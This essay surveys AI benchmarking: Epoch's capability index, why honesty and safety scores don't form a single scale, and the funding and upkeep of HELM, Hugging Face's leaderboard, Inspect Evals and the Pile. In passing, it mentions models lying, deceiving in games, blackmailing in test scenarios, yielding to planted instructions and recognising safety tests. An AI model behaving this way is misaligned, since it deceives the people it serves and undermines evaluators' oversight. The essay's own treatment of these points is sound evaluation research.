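Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 0 and a hard one has D = 2, both with a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the easy one, which implies C = 1. Model B scores 50% on the hard one, which implies C = 2. Model B is more capable despite its lower score, and by the formula it would score 88% on the easy benchmark. In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a program estimates them together with the capabilities. This is possible because enough models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

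The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI. Before fitting the curve, Epoch rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero. On a four-option test, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60%. Epoch also corrects for faulty questions and leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero point is a convention, as is the size of a unit. The same is true of the Celsius scale. A more serious limitation is that capability here means whatever the included benchmarks have in common. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number oversimplifies, that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that the estimates depend on how evaluators ran the tests. The differences in scaffolds and budgets that make individual scores hard to compare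 therefore affect the index too.

### Why honesty has no such scale

Judging by their names, none of the 59 benchmarks tests honesty, deception or goal-directedness. Adding benchmarks that do wouldn't be enough, because the method works only if the benchmarks mostly rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks do this fairly well, but safety benchmarks often don't, as these scores from Wang and colleagues show. All three scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest.

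| Model | Refuses or fails harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Resists planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Recognises harmless runs (R-Judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. One possible reason is that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours weak models. An average of the three columns wouldn't measure any property. Wang and colleagues ran the standard test for a common factor behind their safety and capability scores for the 18 models and found none, though the sample is too small to rule one out.

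These benchmarks test different things, so some disagreement is natural. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examines 40 of them and treats contradictory conclusions as expected. But tests of what seems to be one property don't clearly agree either. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the honesty scores of 12 models on MASK with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception. The correlation was −0.163, far too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The ability to deceive in a game that requires it may not be the same property as a willingness to lie when lying isn't required.

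Measuring honesty also calls for a different score than measuring capability. Epoch takes a model's highest score across settings, because a model that solves a problem under any settings has shown that it can. A model that is honest under its best settings may still lie under others, so a tester would want to measure its typical or worst behavior. The tester would also have to decide how to weigh one serious lie against many trivial ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% score safety only as pass or fail, which ignores severity.

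Researchers have nothing independent to check an honesty score against. They can check a model's code by running it, but to test whether a model is lying, they have to establish what it believes, usually by asking it in another way. Goal-directedness is even harder to measure, because a model that blackmails someone in a scenario might be pursuing a goal or continuing a story.

A narrower scale may be possible. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by known tricks. Both measure harmful compliance, so they should agree, and their agreement suggests that this property is coherent enough to measure. The estimate comes from 19 models, and resampling by developer gives a range from 0.17 to 0.97. Still, building a scale from properties like this one would make more sense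 than starting with "safety" or "honesty" as a whole.

### Which tests developers report

Even for capability, companies' announcements have few tests in common. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) compiled Benchmarking-Cultures-25, a dataset of the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in just one release.

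The most highlighted benchmark, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. If developers chose independently, two announcements picked at random would both include it only about 22% of the time (0.468²). The tenth most highlighted benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one.

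Rarely used benchmarks would do little harm if every developer also reported a common core, and the Epoch index can link models whose benchmarks only partly overlap. Outside evaluators such as Epoch and HELM can also run tests that a developer left out. These remedies don't help with safety, however, because none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, harm or safety. Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, so their finding covers what companies advertise, not everything they test. Developers usually put safety results in the more technical model cards.

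Developers had at least partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. This isn't improper, and a company may be the first to need a test for a new ability. But it gives outsiders another reason to rerun the test, which they can't do if the company keeps the questions private.

### What secrecy protects

The best argument for keeping a test private is that publication can ruin it. Once questions are online, they may end up in training data, and a model can then recall the answers instead of working them out. Publishing a safety test may also make it easier for a model to recognise.

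Keeping benchmark questions private also makes mistakes harder to find. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, so in 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse could review the text-only chemistry and biology ones. It found published evidence that directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. FrontierMath keeps most of its problems private, and outsiders had little chance of catching the errors in its first version, which had an error rate of about 40%. Even when questions are public, people may not act on corrections. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in the 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse had published its review.

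Some secrecy is probably justified for tests that influence decisions about releasing a model, as long as the company being tested isn't the only one with access. An outside body could hold the questions, run them on every company's models, let independent experts inspect them and publish a sample. But testing a closed model normally means sending the questions through its developer's service, so they stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep them.

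Evaluators can avoid relying on secrecy by writing new questions after a model finishes training and publishing them after the test. The next model then needs different questions, and comparing the two models means rerunning the older one on the new set. The older model may no longer be available, as METR found when it changed its tasks.

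## Who maintains a shared resource, and what happens when support ends?

A later researcher needs the model, the questions and working code to rerun a benchmark, and the model and its dictionary to re-examine a latent. Different organisations maintain these parts, and a change by one can break the others' work. Version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's `datasets` library, which many projects use to download data, dropped support for loading scripts, the small programs that fetch and unpack a dataset. This caused problems for the Pile and for some of the tests in Inspect Evals, though nobody had changed either. According to Oumi, a toolkit for training models, the Pile's script no longer works with the new version, and Arcadia Impact reported in its 2025 funding proposal that the update stopped the affected tests from running.

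### HELM after June 2026

HELM's creators intended it as a "living" benchmark that they would keep updating, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. Continual updating ended on 1 June 2026. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software when they have time. The code and existing results stay public, but nobody will add new evaluations to the leaderboards.

The volunteers who maintain HELM still accept code for widely used models and tests, fixes for significant bugs, and updates when a company changes its interface. They don't accept new features, and they no longer have time to support research collaborations. Anyone can still run HELM on a new model, but they have to pay for the run and publish the result elsewhere.

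HELM's core software will probably work for a long time, but many of its tests depend on outside services. Volunteers can adapt the software when a company changes the interface to its models, but they can't restore a model that the company withdraws. In Mai and Liang's MMLU comparison, outsiders can repeat the eight tests of company-run models only while each company offers the same model. They can repeat the other 17 as long as someone keeps a copy of the parameters.

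HELM's policy suggests other evaluation frameworks and lets anyone maintain their own version of the code. Users can therefore replace the software, but much of HELM's value came from one team paying to run every model through the same procedure.

### Why Hugging Face closed its leaderboard

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard because one of its teams had found it nearly impossible to reproduce published scores. The leaderboard ran open models through one fixed version of lm-evaluation-harness on the same hardware. In mid-2024, after testing more than 7,500 models, Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached human level on several of them, and that some developers had probably trained on the test questions or on very similar material. The evaluations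 also had mistakes. In GSM8K, for example, the software cut off a model's answer at the first colon, which penalised wordy models.

The second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard lasted about nine months. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, dates the closure to 13 March 2025 and says the tests were becoming obsolete as models got better at reasoning and acting as agents. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation tools, quotes Hugging Face as worrying that the leaderboard "could encourage people to hill climb irrelevant directions in the field", meaning that developers might keep making small improvements to scores that no longer mattered.

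The next day a Hugging Face user, burtenshaw, welcomed the many specialised leaderboards that remained, because they shared the work instead of leaving it to one company. Another user replied that people who trained their own models now had nowhere to compare them. Hugging Face later launched Community Evals, which lets each benchmark host its own leaderboard and collect results from the models' own pages (Dominguez, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*). This spreads the work, but if many people submit scores from their own set-ups, the scores may again be hard to compare, which is the problem that led Hugging Face to start its leaderboard.

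### Inspect Evals on three-month contracts

When UK AISI launched Inspect Evals in 2024, it said that evaluators lacked shared standards of measurement and called the project a first step towards fixing this. The project's upkeep then depended on short contracts. Arcadia, which had worked under contract to the institute since January 2025, wanted to double its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3. Its £53,000 contract for September to November paid for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time people, because the institute's budget was tight and the total now had to include VAT.

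Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to answer most bug reports and code submissions within three days, but it expected to have fewer than 45. It therefore asked for $50,000 in donations to get through to November, a small sum for software that two governments' institutes used. It said that without the money it would have to either almost stop reviewing code and fixing bugs or cut the managers who dealt with users and funders. Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, two AI safety researchers who direct grants for the funding site Manifund, gave $20,000 and $10,000. Both said that a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the work deserved hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions.

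Jay, who leads the technical work, later wrote that the project was restructuring and that he didn't know how it would turn out. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, was the maintainer by the time it released *inspect-evals 0.22.0*. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, an earlier version of the documentation, had invited contributions from the community, but the project now accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Everyone else can report faults and wait for a response.

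This is understandable, because Arcadia had found that much of its growing workload came from reviewing other people's code. But a user who has already repaired a test can't contribute the repair directly, so other users may write the same fix privately, the kind of duplication Inspect Evals was supposed to end.

### Dictionaries that still work but fall out of use

A dictionary needs much less upkeep than a harness. It is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and the model can use it without relying on a company's service. A Gemma Scope latent should give the same values on Gemma 2 in ten years, apart from tiny rounding differences, but by then most researchers will probably be studying other models.

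Google trained Gemma 3 separately from Gemma 2, so the same direction can represent different things in the two models. This makes the cosine test, which matches latents between two dictionaries of one model, meaningless for matching latents across the two models. A researcher could instead run the same texts through both models and look for latents that are active on the same words. A match would show that the two latents respond to similar text. Given the steering results, it would not show that they affect the models' output in the same way.

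Google DeepMind says that ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers, will replace the 2024 dictionaries with Gemma Scope 2 in its course material.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after its interpretability team had lowered the priority of basic SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that SAEs had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and that other groups had reported similar disappointments with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They didn't consider any single failure decisive, but they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they still considered SAEs useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and finding faults in datasets. They said they might return to the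 research if its main problems became easier to solve.

Publishing a tool is consistent with doing less research on the method behind it. The team had already found one way to improve the original release. It had trained the chat model's SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, and further training on real conversations gave better results. Gemma Scope 2 includes that step. The risk is that few other groups could afford to make the next set. If Google doesn't produce dictionaries for later Gemma models, researchers will have to choose between an old model that has them and a new one that doesn't.

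### The text behind Pythia

Pythia's checkpoints are useful partly because researchers can look up what text from the Pile each one was trained on. That has become harder. According to monology's *No longer downloadable (and solution!)*, The Eye, which hosted the Pile, took it down, apparently because of copyright. EleutherAI's *pile* page has a description and the loading script but not the text. Some institutions have kept copies for their own users. For example, Hyak's *The Pile* lists one on a University of Washington computing cluster.

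Monology also published a reduced copy without five of the Pile's 22 sources: Books3, BookCorpus2, OpenSubtitles, YouTube subtitles and OpenWebText2. The copy is still large, but researchers can't use it to find out what was in a particular Pythia batch. The training program joined documents and cut them into fixed-length sequences, so removing some documents changes where the later sequences begin and end.

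Word counts also become unreliable. Suppose one name occurs 1,000 times in the full Pile, 700 of them in film subtitles, and another occurs 600 times, all in scientific papers. Without the subtitles, the reduced copy would contain the first name 300 times and the second 600 times, so the second would seem more common. An experiment on whether models know more about common names could then reach the wrong conclusion.

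Studies that need only the checkpoints, such as the searches for circuits, are unaffected. The experiments on pronouns, memorisation and word frequency need the original text, as would anyone training Pythia's larger sizes with new seeds. Researchers who hold the full text, or the tokenised batches made from it, can still do this work. Others have to find a copy, check that it is complete and decide whether they can legally use it.

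EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* presents an 8-terabyte successor to the Pile, made up of openly licensed and public-domain text, along with two models trained on it. Copyright owners have much less reason to demand its removal, so it would be a safer basis for a future suite. It can't replace the Pile for research on Pythia, because Pythia was trained on different text.

### What each remedy preserves

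| Remedy | What it lets a later researcher do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen software version | Run a test under the old rules | Keep outside services working |
| Archived answers | Mark the answers again or analyse them in a new way | Show how a model would answer a different prompt |
| Open weights | Run the same model again | Supply missing questions or training text |
| Overlapping measurements | Relate old scores to new ones | Include models that have already gone |
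| Stable funding | Rely on someone to make repairs | Make a poor test worth keeping |

Hugging Face kept the scores on its first leaderboard comparable by freezing its version of the harness. But EleutherAI went on changing the harness, so people who ran newer versions got different scores from Hugging Face's. For the second leaderboard, the two organisations updated the harness together and gave the leaderboard's tasks their own configuration files. Hugging Face also began writing tests to check that scores on those tasks stayed the same as the harness changed. This is better than freezing the whole harness, because maintainers can still update the rest of it.

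Saved model answers are enough to correct a scoring error, but an error in the prompt means running the models again. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its scoring of MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had rejected some correct answers because of their formatting. According to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions. The average MATH-Hard score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

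The leaderboard's old results are still online, and other researchers have used them in new studies. Kearns used them to test two existing methods of estimating capability from benchmark scores, and found that the estimates often measured little more than the model's size.

Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that a company can change a closed model without outsiders knowing, so an old score may no longer describe the current model. Open weights solve this problem, which archives can't, but outsiders also need the test questions to repeat an evaluation. In January 2025 a user, T145, asked in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?* whether the loss of public access to MATH-Hard had halted the leaderboard. Hugging Face replied that its own evaluations could still use the dataset. But outsiders who had not already downloaded it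 could not repeat the test, even if they had every model on the leaderboard.

Overlapping measurements can also expose faults in the old standard. When Hugging Face changed its benchmarks in 2024, it compared results for models tested on both sets. Scores on the old and new mathematics tests generally rose together, but some models that had scored zero on GSM8K because of the colon did quite well on the new test, while others that had scored highly on GSM8K got almost nothing. Without the overlap, the first group might have looked like models that were good only at harder mathematics. METR found when it revised its tasks that older models can become unavailable, so it is safer to make the comparison before the old test closes.

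Inspect Evals had public funding, but its contracts were too short for its maintainers to plan ahead. Governments, companies and academics can all use such a library without paying for it, so each has a reason to leave the funding to others. This is a good argument for public funding that lasts several years. But a fixed commitment could keep maintainers working on tests nobody needs, so it would make sense to fund the upkeep of the collection as a whole and let them decide which tests to drop.

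### When a standard should lapse

Hugging Face's reason for closing its leaderboard applies to other standards too. As long as a popular ranking accepts new entries, developers have a reason to improve their place in it, even if its tests have stopped being informative. The tests may also reward the wrong behavior. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most of the leaderboard's final benchmarks generally gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model would usually score higher by guessing than by admitting uncertainty. Maintaining such a ranking also takes engineers away from building a better one.

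The case for closing a benchmark is weaker when nothing else measures the same property. If HELM's users move to leaderboards that report only accuracy, for example, they won't be able to see how newer models compare on calibration, bias and toxicity.

A test that is too easy for the best models can still suit small ones. The smaller Pythia models already do no better than chance on some benchmarks, so replacing every old test with a harder one would leave researchers with fewer ways to study how small models learn.

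Closing a leaderboard to new entries does little damage if the old answers and scoring code stay public and some models have been scored on both the old benchmark and its replacement. Hugging Face did most of this when it changed benchmarks in 2024. When it closed the leaderboard in 2025, it kept the results online, but there was no single successor to compare them with.
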